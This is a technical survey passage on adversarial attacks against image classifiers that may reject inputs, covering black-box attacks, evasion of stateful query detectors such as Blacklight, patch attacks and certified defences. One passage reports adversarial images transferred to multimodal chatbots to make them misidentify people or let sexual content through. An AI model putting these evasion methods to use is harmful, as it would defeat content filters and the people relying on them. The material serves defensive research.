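Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate the gradient with a method called NES (natural evolution strategies). The attacker draws random directions uᵢ, queries the image a small distance σ along each direction and the same distance the opposite way, and averages the differences:

g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

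where F is the quantity to raise and n is the number of directions. The attacker then takes a PGD step with this estimate.

In the toy classifier, let F be ln p_B − ln p_A, which the attacker can compute from the reply. Moving the input by σ = 0.01 times the direction (1, −1, −1, 1) gives F = −0.91, and moving it the opposite way gives F = −1.09, so the slope is 0.18 / 0.02 = 9. The direction (1, −1, 1, −1) gives a slope of 35. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging the two results gives a gradient estimate of (22, −22, 13, −13). The true gradient is (12, −10, 8, −5), so four queries happen to be enough to get every sign right. A real image has thousands of values and needs far more queries. On an ImageNet classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.05, the targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries.

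*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which later became part of AutoAttack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. Its L∞ version first adds random vertical stripes that use the whole perturbation budget. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts each colour channel inside it to one end of the allowed range, and keeps the change only if the gap between the true class's score and the best wrong score shrinks. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. On a 32 × 32 image, for example, squares that initially cover 5% of the image start 7 pixels wide and are 4 pixels wide after 50 iterations. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier L∞ attack.

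If the classifier returns its scores even for images it rejects, the attacker only has to change the attack's objective and continue after the first misclassification. Stutz and colleagues did this when they tested CCAT, adapting both NES and Square to maximise the largest wrong-class probability.

The search is much harder if the classifier returns ⊥ instead of scores for rejected inputs. In the linear example with a threshold of 0.9, the classifier rejects everything between distances 0.080 and 0.520, so a search that starts at the clean image stops receiving scores long before it reaches an accepted error. Square may stop receiving them immediately, because its initial stripes could put the image in the rejection region, where the attack has no scores for comparing squares.

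The attacker can instead start from a genuine image of the target class and move it toward the original image. Ilyas and colleagues designed such an attack for services that return scores for only the top few classes. It alternates between pulling the image closer to the original and raising the target's probability, while keeping the target on the list of returned classes. This procedure suits a classifier that rejects, since the attacker can treat ⊥ like the target dropping off the list. When the reply contained only the top class and its probability, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. That classifier never rejected, so the query count is only a rough guide to how many queries an attacker would need to work around ⊥.

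An attacker can also estimate the threshold from the scores on accepted images. Suppose the attacker knows that the classifier in the linear example accepts the clean image and rejects the one at distance 0.5. Repeatedly halving the interval between accepted and rejected distances gives ⊥ at 0.25 and 0.125, a confidence of 0.915 at 0.0625, ⊥ at 0.094 and a confidence of 0.902 at 0.078. After these five queries the attacker knows that the threshold is at most 0.902, and more queries would bring the estimate closer to 0.9.

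### Searching with labels alone

Decision-based attacks need only the predicted class. The first, the Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong. It takes a small random step, then a step towards the original image, and discards any move that makes the classifier right again. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the attack needs more than 100,000 queries on ImageNet.

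HopSkipJump uses its queries more efficiently by estimating a direction:

1. Run a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original, and stop just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. Add small random changes uᵢ to this image. Record φᵢ = 1 if the changed image is misclassified and −1 if it isn't, and average (φᵢ − φ̄)uᵢ, where φ̄ is the mean of the φᵢ.
3. Take a step in the resulting direction, halving its length until the image is misclassified, and repeat.

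*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared several such attacks on an ImageNet network. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L∞ distance of 8/255. The last column gives the share of queries that returned the class the attacker was trying to avoid.

| Attack | Norm | Queries | Unwanted class |
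|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 74% |

RayS considers only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, which suits the L∞ norm.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reduces the search, using an encoder to compress the image to a much shorter list of numbers. It searches over those numbers and turns the result back into an image with a generator.

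### Treating ⊥ as failure

*BlackboxBench* (2023) defines the label-only problem as finding the closest image to the original for which a test Ω equals 1. For a classifier that always answers, Ω is 1 if the predicted class is wrong. If the classifier can also reject inputs, the attacker sets Ω to 0 for rejections (⊥) too and can leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

Suppose the attacker in the linear example has found an accepted error at distance 1. The classifier still rejects when the logit gap z is between −2.197 and 2.197.

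| Distance tried | z | Reply | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | −2.00 | ⊥ | 0.500 to 1.000 |
| 0.750 | −4.50 | Wrong class | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 0.625 | −3.25 | Wrong class | 0.500 to 0.625 |
| 0.563 | −2.63 | Wrong class | 0.500 to 0.563 |
| 0.531 | −2.31 | Wrong class | 0.500 to 0.531 |
| 0.516 | −2.16 | ⊥ | 0.516 to 0.531 |

The search converges to 0.520, where accepted errors begin, rather than to the ordinary boundary at 0.300. With the old test, which counts any reply other than the true class as a success, it would converge to 0.080. That result is useful to an attacker who wants to force a rejection, but not to one who wants an error.

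HopSkipJump's direction estimate also works against classifiers that can reject inputs. With a confidence threshold, the outer edge of the rejection region is where the wrong class's probability equals the threshold. By recording 1 for an accepted error and −1 for ⊥, an attacker can therefore estimate the direction in which that probability rises fastest, the same direction a white-box attacker would follow.

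The hard part is finding a starting image. An untargeted attack can often start from random noise that the classifier assigns to some wrong class. If the classifier rejects noise, it returns ⊥ for every query and the search gets no information to guide it. The attacker can instead start from a real photograph of another class, since a usable classifier has to accept most of those. Targeted attacks already assume that the attacker has such a photograph. In *GuidedRay* (2026), for example, the attacker has at least one image that the classifier correctly assigns to the target class. Rejection may therefore make an untargeted attack about as hard to start as a targeted one, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

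### Using ⊥ as information

A visible ⊥ also shows that the classifier is becoming unsure. In the linear example, the first ⊥ comes at 27% of the distance at which a classifier without rejection would change its answer. An attacker could exploit this without having any image of another class:

1. From the clean image, move in a random direction until the reply is ⊥, then use a binary search to find the edge.
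2. Add small random changes there, recording 1 for ⊥ and −1 for the true class. Their average estimates the direction in which the true class's confidence falls fastest.
3. Return to the clean image and double the distance along this direction until a wrong class appears. With tries at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the first three give ⊥ and the last gives an accepted error.
4. Start the ordinary search from that image, treating ⊥ as failure.

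Step 3 is the step most likely to fail in a deep network. The best direction may change before the input leaves the rejection region, and the lost confidence may spread over several wrong classes so that none reaches the threshold.

Concealing ⊥ is difficult. A generic error message could also mean a timeout or an unreadable file, so the attacker has to repeat some queries, but can treat a message that keeps coming back for the same image as ⊥. If the system returns nothing, the attacker can detect rejection the same way, but more slowly. The defender could return a random class instead, but Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, point out that this might give the attacker a misclassification of an unaltered image. If a fallback model supplies the answer, the attacker sees an ordinary class and searches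 against the two models combined.

Miller and colleagues argue that rejecting queries can leak the least information to an attacker who is training a copy of the classifier. They cite work in which roughly ten thousand queries were enough to closely copy a commercial classifier. A reply of ⊥ hides which class the model favours but reveals where the rejection region is, so whether rejecting helps the defender depends on which of these the attacker needs to know.

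### When queries have different prices

Debenedetti and colleagues object to counting all queries equally, because a content filter may suspend the account of anyone who submits images it flags. Salmani and colleagues give the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about 5 to 10 violations. If half of the attacker's queries are flagged and the limit is 10, the account lasts about 20 posts.

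The same reasoning applies if ⊥ sends an image to a human reviewer or counts against the account. When one kind of reply carries c times the penalty of the other, Salmani and colleagues test a point 1/(c + 1) of the way into the search interval from the end known to be safe, rather than the midpoint, so most replies carry the smaller penalty. At c = 1,000, ordinary binary search incurs about 2.5 times the total penalty of their method. They also take HopSkipJump's random samples from deeper inside the misclassified region, where fewer draw the larger penalty, and give more weight to those that do. With a total penalty of 250,000 and c = 1,000, these changes cut HopSkipJump's median L2 distance on one ImageNet network from 23.72 to 12.28.

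In these attacks, the attacker is penalized when the classifier returns the true class. For a classifier that rejects, the attacker would count ⊥ as a penalized reply too, and the method would need no other change. Penalizing rejections therefore slows the attack more than hiding them does, although it also penalizes honest users whose inputs are wrongly rejected.

### Attacks prepared on another model

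A transfer attack needs no search on the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a gradient attack on it and submits the resulting image to the target. This relies on the fact that different networks tend to make the same mistakes. High confidence in one wrong class matters even more here than in a white-box attack, because a small difference between the two models can cause the target to reject a borderline image. If ⊥ is visible, the attacker can also prepare many candidates and discard the rejected ones.

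In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) propose a defence against such attacks. They add an extra class called NULL and train the network to give it more probability the more an image has been changed. To set the target probabilities for NULL, they first attack held-out images with a method that changes one pixel at a time. If 50% of these attacks succeed with fewer than a given number of changed pixels, the NULL target for an image with that many changes is 0.5. With ten classes and a target of 0.9 for the true class on clean images, the changed image's targets are 0.45 for the true class, 0.5 for NULL and about 0.006 for each wrong class.

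Without NULL labelling, an attacker with 150 labelled digits and no access to the target could make an MNIST network output a chosen wrong class for 66% of images by changing 10% of the pixels. With it, no attack on MNIST transferred, and on a dataset of German traffic signs the success rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for L∞ attacks. Accuracy on clean images changed little, from 99.35% to 99.46% on MNIST and from 97.77% to 97.37% on the signs.

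Hosseini and colleagues also let the attacker query the target and train a substitute on its outputs, including NULL as a class. This helped the attacker little, because the target returned NULL for most queries, which revealed little about its other boundaries.

These tests leave out the attackers most likely to succeed, those who search on the target itself, as HopSkipJump does, or know its parameters. On the traffic signs, the network usually gave the right class after small changes and NULL after large ones, and made its errors in between. An attacker who sees the replies could find that middle range by resubmitting the same perturbation at several strengths. It is also discouraging that Carlini and Wagner had a 98% success rate on MNIST against a similar extra class without access to its parameters.

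*AlignFix* (Nirala, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that checks whether two models agree, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. The two rely on different features, so an image made to fool one often leaves the other fairly accurate. The defence nudges the incoming image towards the class that the ordinary model predicts, using a loss from both models. If the models then agree, it accepts that prediction. Otherwise, it returns the adversarially trained model's original prediction. Nirala and colleagues report that this is highly effective against score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks on CIFAR and ImageNet.

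AlignFix never outputs ⊥, so an attacker can't see disagreement or use it to force a rejection. A designer could return ⊥ on disagreement instead, which would avoid some errors but show the attacker where disagreement begins. Against either version, an attacker could craft an image on two substitute models, one trained each way, and transfer it to the target. An image that fools both substitutes is more likely to pass the check.

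Transfer also works on large commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD against several public CLIP models, which represent images and text in a common form. They then gave the altered images to chatbots that accept pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or let through sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Zhang and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because a real attacker could test variants privately and publish only one that works.

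These models can decline a request, which resembles rejection but is triggered by the content they detect in an image rather than by low confidence. A perturbation that makes a forbidden image register as harmless removes that trigger.

### Rejecting by the history of queries

Most attacks that query the target send it a long series of similar images. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a record of past queries to catch the attack while it is still searching for an image that fools the classifier. Their detector turns each image into a short list of numbers, measures its average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, and bans the account if the distance is too small.

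An attacker can get around a ban by opening more accounts. Blacklight, a defence from 2020, therefore keeps one record for all users and rejects the query rather than banning the account. It rounds the pixel values, computes hashes (short codes) from many overlapping segments of the image and keeps 50 of them. If too many match those of an earlier query, it returns ⊥, even if the classifier is entirely sure of the image's class. This kind of rule cannot detect a transfer attack that submits a single image, because the attacker has sent no similar queries before it.

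A history rule interferes with the last steps of a binary search, where the queries are close together. If the linear classifier also rejected any query within 0.05 of an earlier one, the search in the table above would get its last useful reply at 0.563, and the attacker would have to accept a perturbation about 8% larger than necessary.

Feng and colleagues used the defence's rejections to tune their attack, OARS. It first sends test queries with random noise of different strengths and uses a binary search to find the weakest noise that keeps rejections below a tolerable rate. It then uses noise of that strength to estimate gradients, and draws a new sample whenever the reply is ⊥. It chooses its step sizes and when to end each binary search in the same way. The table shows success rates against Blacklight and the average number of queries in successful attacks. The NES and HopSkipJump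 attacks were targeted.

| Attack | Without OARS, both datasets | With OARS, CIFAR-10 | With OARS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | 0% | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The 0% success rates overstate the defence's strength because those runs ended at the first rejection. The success rate of SurFree, another label-only attack, rose from 0% to 79% on CIFAR-10 just by drawing a new query after each rejection. Redrawing alone did not help NES or HopSkipJump, so they needed the tuning.

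The extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per image at the prices online services charged. Against the detector that bans accounts, Square needed two accounts on average and HopSkipJump needed 21. Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased false rejections from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attack queries a stateful defence can detect at a given false positive rate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

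Newer detectors look at how queries change, not only how similar they are. *Mind the Gap* (2025) analyses the changes from one query to the next, which follow recognisable patterns in query-based attacks. Spacing the queries farther apart, as OARS does, might not hide these patterns, but an attacker who knows about the detector could also try to vary the changes.

A shared record also lets an attacker force rejections without perturbing the victim's image. An attacker who can guess what someone else will submit, such as a widely shared picture or the view from a fixed camera, could submit a near-copy first and make the system reject the victim's query as a repeat. Separate records for each account would prevent this, but they would also let the attacker spread a search over several accounts.

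## Attacks not limited to small changes of an image

A perturbation budget limits the attacker and lets a tester assume that the altered image still belongs to its original class. Real attackers can ignore the budget, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, photographing an object from an odd angle or submitting a picture of something that is in none of the classes. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that images within 16 grey levels of some ImageNet test image make up less than one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ of all possible images of that size. Nearly all the others are noise, so the figure exaggerates what the budget leaves out, but the budget still leaves out a lot. Without a budget, someone also has to decide for each kind of attack whether the classifier should give the true class or reject the image.

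### Stickers, rotations and printed signs

An adversarial patch is a small region that the attacker can fill with any pixel values. If p is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ u,

where u holds the patch's contents and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can run PGD on u, keeping its values between 0 and 1 but otherwise leaving them free, and try several positions. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of the pixels but can change the image by an L2 distance of up to 55. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of only 12. Against a confidence threshold, the search continues past the first error, as before. If the object is still recognisable beside the patch, the best response is its true class, and rejection is second best.

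Attacks that rotate and shift an image are even simpler. The attacker chooses only an angle and two distances, so they can try every combination on a grid and keep the one the classifier handles worst. This search uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. Norms are a poor measure of these changes. For example, shifting a black-and-white checkerboard by one square changes every pixel by the full range, yet the image is still a checkerboard. The classifier should normally still output the original class, although a "6" turned upside down becomes a "9".

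Colour and brightness changes can also have very few parameters. In the toy classifier with a threshold of 0.6, brightening all four pixels equally by 17 grey levels forces a rejection, and brightening them by 69 causes an accepted error, with the brightest pixel capped at 255. The gradient attack needed only 3 levels for the rejection and 13 for the accepted error. However, a person would still see the same picture after the brightening, so a rejection at 17 levels is a failure of the classifier.

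A printed object has to fool the classifier from many angles and in different light. The attacker therefore maximises the average of ln pₜ(R(x′)) over random transformations R, such as resizing, tilting and changes of lighting, where t is the target class. This average can be high even when the classifier rejects some views, so the attacker should also check how many views pass the threshold. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) describes printed signs made this way. Some were slightly altered logos, while others were custom signs with no limit on the changes inside a chosen area. The custom signs had a targeted success rate of 95.2% against a network that was 98.5% accurate on ordinary traffic signs. The classifier should still label an altered stop sign "stop", but it should reject an altered logo because a logo is not a traffic sign.

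### Starting from an image of no class

If an image belongs to none of the classes, every class is a wrong answer, so an attacker succeeds by raising any class's probability to the threshold for acceptance. They can start from noise or an unrelated photograph. The earlier definition of robust error doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every image has a true class y.

Sehwag and colleagues studied these attacks on 11 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They started from out-of-distribution images, which come from outside the training distribution. These were taken from the other datasets, the VOC12 photograph collection, 10,000 photographs from the internet and Gaussian noise. For each starting image they chose a target class and ran PGD for 100 to 1,000 iterations. They set a perturbation budget even though there was no true class to preserve, partly because an attacker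 may want to keep what the image shows and partly to measure how close successful attacks are to ordinary images.

They tested two detectors that reject images as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence is low. ODIN slightly perturbs each image and divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax. The other, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns to give every class the same probability on artificial images near the edge of the training data. Both accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Before the attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the images from each outside source, and the calibrated classifier caught 83.5% of those from ImageNet and 88.3% from VOC12. The table shows the percentage that each detector missed after the attack.

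| Detector and budget | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | MNIST | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 8/255 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 72.6 | 0.0 |
| ODIN, 16/255 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 4.2 |
| Calibrated, 8/255 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 | 4.6 | 20.9 |
| Calibrated, 16/255 | 47.5 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 5.2 | 21.9 |

The attack maximised the target's probability and was not otherwise adapted to the detectors. That was enough against ODIN, which accepts inputs with high confidence. ODIN's good results on noise depended on the network used, and with a different network the attack from noise evaded it nearly every time. The calibrated classifier appears more robust, but doubling the attack's budget hardly changed the results, and even an attack with no limit failed on some images. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that uninformative gradients hindered the attack, so the true miss rates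 are probably higher than 47%.

Adversarial training protected networks less well on unfamiliar images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, attacks with random targets succeeded on 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet images and 87.9% of noise images. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, they succeeded on 1.5% of digits and 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Part of the gap is expected, because a digit has a true class that the network has learned to predict. The training also enforced stable answers only near digits. Even a network trained to be provably robust on MNIST gave the attacker's class for 72.1% of altered ImageNet images, because the proofs cover only inputs close to the images they start from.

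Such an attack can also waste people's time. Sehwag and colleagues used 30 harmless images, including digits, clothes and noise, to attack Clarifai's commercial content filter. With about 3,000 queries per image, they got it to label all 30 as explicit, suggestive, gory or drug-related. Someone with many accounts could flood human moderators with such images, much as forced rejections fill a reviewer's queue.

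The proposed defence adds a background class and trains it on attacked images from outside the dataset. Including 5,000 ImageNet images in training cut the attack's success rate on other ImageNet images from 44.9% to 7.4%. Using VOC12 images instead reduced it to 15.8%, so the defence gave some protection against a source the network hadn't seen. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 1 percentage point with one outside source and 3.1 with four. These results are encouraging, but the tests covered only a handful of sources, and an attacker can start from any image. CCAT's good results against norms absent from its training, published the following year, also need a stronger test.

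### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, provided that people agreed on what it showed. A defender's model had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The organisers chose birds and bicycles because people tell them apart easily and ordinary networks can do so perfectly on clean images.

The rules let a model abstain on at most 20% of a private set of clean images, and it had to classify the other 80% correctly. It could abstain on any attacker's image. But misclassifying a single attacker's image without abstaining was enough to break the model, whereas a robust error rate measures the share of images an attacker can break. Attackers had the model's full code and parameters. A defence that survived for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

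An image counted as a break only if at least three human judges all agreed with certainty that it showed one of the two classes and not the other. The object had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and had to fill at least half of the picture. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives a bird riding a bicycle and random noise as examples of images that the organisers would discard. The contest therefore allowed new photographs, composites and computer-generated birds, but did not cover confident answers to images that belong to neither class.

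Before opening it, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks: a grid of rotations and shifts, the Boundary Attack, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's scores. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists accuracy at 80% coverage, in per cent:

| Model | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, two-class MNIST | 0 | 19.6 | 0 |
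| Ordinary ResNet, birds and bicycles | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2, birds and bicycles | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, birds and bicycles | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Resistance to one kind of attack was poor evidence of resistance to another. The ordinary ResNet did well against rotations but failed against tiny pixel changes, and the adversarially trained MNIST network did better against SPSA than against rotations.

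Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the last model in the table in December 2019. Its perfect score doesn't show that it would have survived the contest, because the warm-up attacks were fixed. Brown and colleagues had shown that passing such attacks was weak evidence by writing a worthless defence that stopped both of the attacks based on small pixel changes. The defence added random noise to the image, which kept moving the boundary that the Boundary Attack follows, and it returned only zeros and ones, which left SPSA no slope to estimate.

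The full contest seems never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing the launch, according to a status note on a copy of the project page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. The contest was meant to settle whether a model free to abstain can avoid every confident mistake on an easy task, but it apparently never tested this.

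### Alarms against patches

A defender can prove some guarantees against patch attacks without knowing how the attacker searches for a patch. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) aims to raise an alarm, which is a rejection with a stated reason, rather than recover the true class.

The simplest such defence is one-mask agreement. The defender chooses a fixed set of masks so that any patch up to a certain size lies completely under at least one of them. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image, it is enough to use 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels in a six-by-six grid, with starting points at most 33 pixels apart. The classifier labels the unmasked image and all 36 masked copies. If any copy gets a different label from the unmasked image, the defence raises an alarm.

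Suppose that every masked copy of a clean image gets the true class y. An attacker now adds a patch anywhere. One of the masks hides it completely, and that masked copy is identical to the one made from the clean image, so its label is still y. If the patched image as a whole gets another label, the two disagree and the alarm goes off. If it gets y, the answer is right. No patch of that size can cause an accepted error, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. (Tramèr's theorem, which relates perturbation distances, doesn't cover this threat model.)

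Recovering the class is harder because the defender has to decide which masked copy's label to trust. When the labels differ, *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses a second round of masking. It takes a copy whose label differs from the majority and covers it with each mask in turn. If the label never changes, the first mask probably hid the patch, and that label becomes the answer. The guarantee requires the classifier to give the right label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means 630 pairs as well as the 36 single masks.

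Xiang and Mittal's own alarm masks the network's internal features instead of the pixels, which is much faster, and ignores masked predictions with low confidence. On ImageNet, it had 60.9% clean accuracy and 39.0% certified accuracy, compared with 54.6% and 26.0% for an earlier method of theirs that recovers the class.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which extends the guarantee of detecting patch attacks to images for which some masked copies get a wrong label, provided that those copies have a confidence below a threshold τ. HiCert raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, or the same label with a confidence below τ. So if the copy whose mask covers the patch gets a wrong label with a confidence below τ, HiCert raises an alarm whether or not that label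 matches the whole image's.

The next table compares HiCert with one-mask agreement and with two defences that recover the class. The figures for those two defences come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). All figures are percentages for ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, but the underlying networks differ.

| Defence | Response to an attack | Clean images answered correctly | Certified accuracy |
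|---|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement | Alarm | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | Alarm | 61.4 | 77.9 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | Alarm | 42.4 | 82.0 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | Alarm | 13.7 | 82.4 |
| PatchCURE | True class | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | True class | 81.3 | 39.5 |

HiCert's certified accuracy includes clean images that set off the alarm. At τ = 0.8, the alarm goes off for 48.6% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly, compared with 16.0% under one-mask agreement. At τ = 1, it would go off for every image, and certified accuracy would equal the network's ordinary accuracy of 82.5%. Under Tramèr's criterion, which requires a correct answer on the clean image, HiCert scores 42.4% at τ = 0.8 and one-mask agreement scores 69.3%. HiCert is the better choice only if a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm. In one test with real patches on ImageNet, HiCert caught every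 harmful version of 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for one-mask agreement.

Alarms do better than recovery by Tramèr's criterion, but only because that criterion doesn't count forced rejections. *CrossCert* (2024) points out that a masking alarm always goes off in the cases a recovery method is designed for, even when that method would return the right class. An attacker who wants to stop a car can therefore use any patch that changes the label. If forced rejections count as errors, the alarm provides no guarantee, but PatchCURE guarantees the right class for 53.4% of images.

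All these certified accuracies are computed from clean images, but in use nobody knows whether an image already has a patch. MRCert is meant to certify the answer without that knowledge, using up to four masks at once. Among ImageNet images on which a real 16-pixel patch had fooled the network, MRCert returned the right class with a valid certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE could certify none.

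### When people disagree about the image

The contest discarded ambiguous images, but an attacker can make them on purpose. Miller and colleagues point to published attacks that left digits so speckled that "don't know" may be the most reasonable answer. An attacker might also alter a "3", while staying within the budget, until five of ten people read it as a "3" and five as an "8".

The standard robust error accepts only "3", which requires the classifier to know something that people looking at the same image don't. The robust error with rejection also allows ⊥, which seems right, but it still counts "8" as an error and "3" as correct. If the votes are treated as probabilities, Chow's rule gives another way to decide. Either answer then has an expected penalty of 0.5, so rejecting is better whenever its penalty c is below 0.5. If eight of the ten people read a "3", answering "3" has an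 expected penalty of only 0.2, so with c = 0.3 the classifier should answer despite the disagreement.

The distance between an original image and its changed version is a poor guide to whether people will read the two differently. Changing a few pixels may be enough to make people read a carelessly written "4" as a "9", while a clear "1" can stay readable under a lot of speckle. A measure that penalises every rejection within a fixed distance would therefore also penalise rejecting the ambiguous "4".

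Requiring the judges to be unanimous reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each of three judges were equally likely to see a bird or a bicycle, and judged independently, all three would agree a quarter of the time. They would unanimously contradict the classifier, whatever it answered, one time in eight. The contest allowed ten submissions a day, so an attacker with ten such images would have about a 74% chance of an undeserved break against a model that always answered, and no chance against one that abstained on those images. The contest made such breaks less likely by instructing judges to be sure that nobody else would disagree, and it let defenders appeal.

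A classifier can respond correctly to an image and still do what the attacker wants. For example, if someone smudges the digits on another person's payment form until nobody can read them, the classifier should reject the image, but the payment will still be late.

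## How much a rejection option can help

Under the usual threat model, the option to reject inputs lets a classifier cope with perturbations about twice as large, and this is roughly its whole benefit. Tramèr illustrates this with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. In the first, a classifier that always answers has a robust accuracy of 90% against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. In the second, a classifier that may reject altered images has a robust accuracy of 90% against changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr proved that each claim implies the other if running time doesn't matter, even though the second sounds more modest because noticing an attack seems easier than finding the right class in spite of it.

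### From a detector to a classifier that always answers

The first theorem starts with a classifier f that may reject and whose robust error with rejection, T(ε), is β. From f it builds a classifier g that always answers and whose standard robust error at half the distance, S(ε/2), is at most β. Given an input x̂, g works as follows:

1. Run f on x̂. If f accepts, return its class.
2. If f rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return f's class for that input.
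3. If f rejects every one of them, return a random class.

Suppose f is robust on a clean image x of class y, meaning that f classifies x as y and gives every input within ε of x either y or ⊥. An attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, it outputs y. If f rejects x̂, g searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that f accepts, and at least one exists because x qualifies. Any input x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x, so f classifies it as y too. Therefore, g is robust at ε/2 on every image where f is robust at ε.

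In the linear example with a threshold of 0.9, the classifier rejects inputs between distances 0.080 and 0.520 and misclassifies accepted inputs only beyond 0.520, so it is robust with rejection at ε = 0.51. If an attacker moves the image by 0.255, into the rejection region, the search covers distances from 0 to 0.51. The classifier assigns the true class to every input it accepts in that range.

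Error-correcting codes have the same property. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

### From a classifier to a detector

The second theorem gives the reverse construction, turning a classifier g that always answers and has S(ε/2) = β into a classifier f with T(ε) at most β. Given x̂, f runs g and then searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that g puts in a different class. If there is one, f rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns g's answer.

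Suppose g is robust at ε/2 on a clean image x, meaning that g gives the class y to everything within ε/2 of x. The search finds no other class there, so f accepts x and answers y. Suppose also that an attacker finds an x̂ within ε of x that f accepts with a wrong class k. Since f accepts x̂, g must give k to everything within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so g would have to give it both y and k, which is impossible.

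Tramèr states this theorem for any distance measure, but the last step needs a midpoint. L2 and L∞ provide one if pixel values can vary continuously, but L0 doesn't. For example, with ε = 1 in L0, robustness at ε/2 only means classifying the clean image correctly, which gives no protection against an attacker who changes one pixel.

| | Detector to classifier | Classifier to detector |
|---|---|---|
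| Starting point | T(ε) = β | S(ε/2) = β |
| Result | S(ε/2) ≤ β | T(ε) ≤ β |
| Clean accuracy | At least as high as before | Falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
| Training data needed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Running time | Search of all inputs within ε/2 | Search of all inputs within ε/2 |

Neither construction retrains anything, so the amount of training data needed (sample complexity) stays the same. But the running time is far too long to be practical, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and there are about 10²⁹³¹ ways to change them by up to 4 grey levels each. A gradient search is much faster, but it may miss the relevant input, and the proofs require a search that always finds it.

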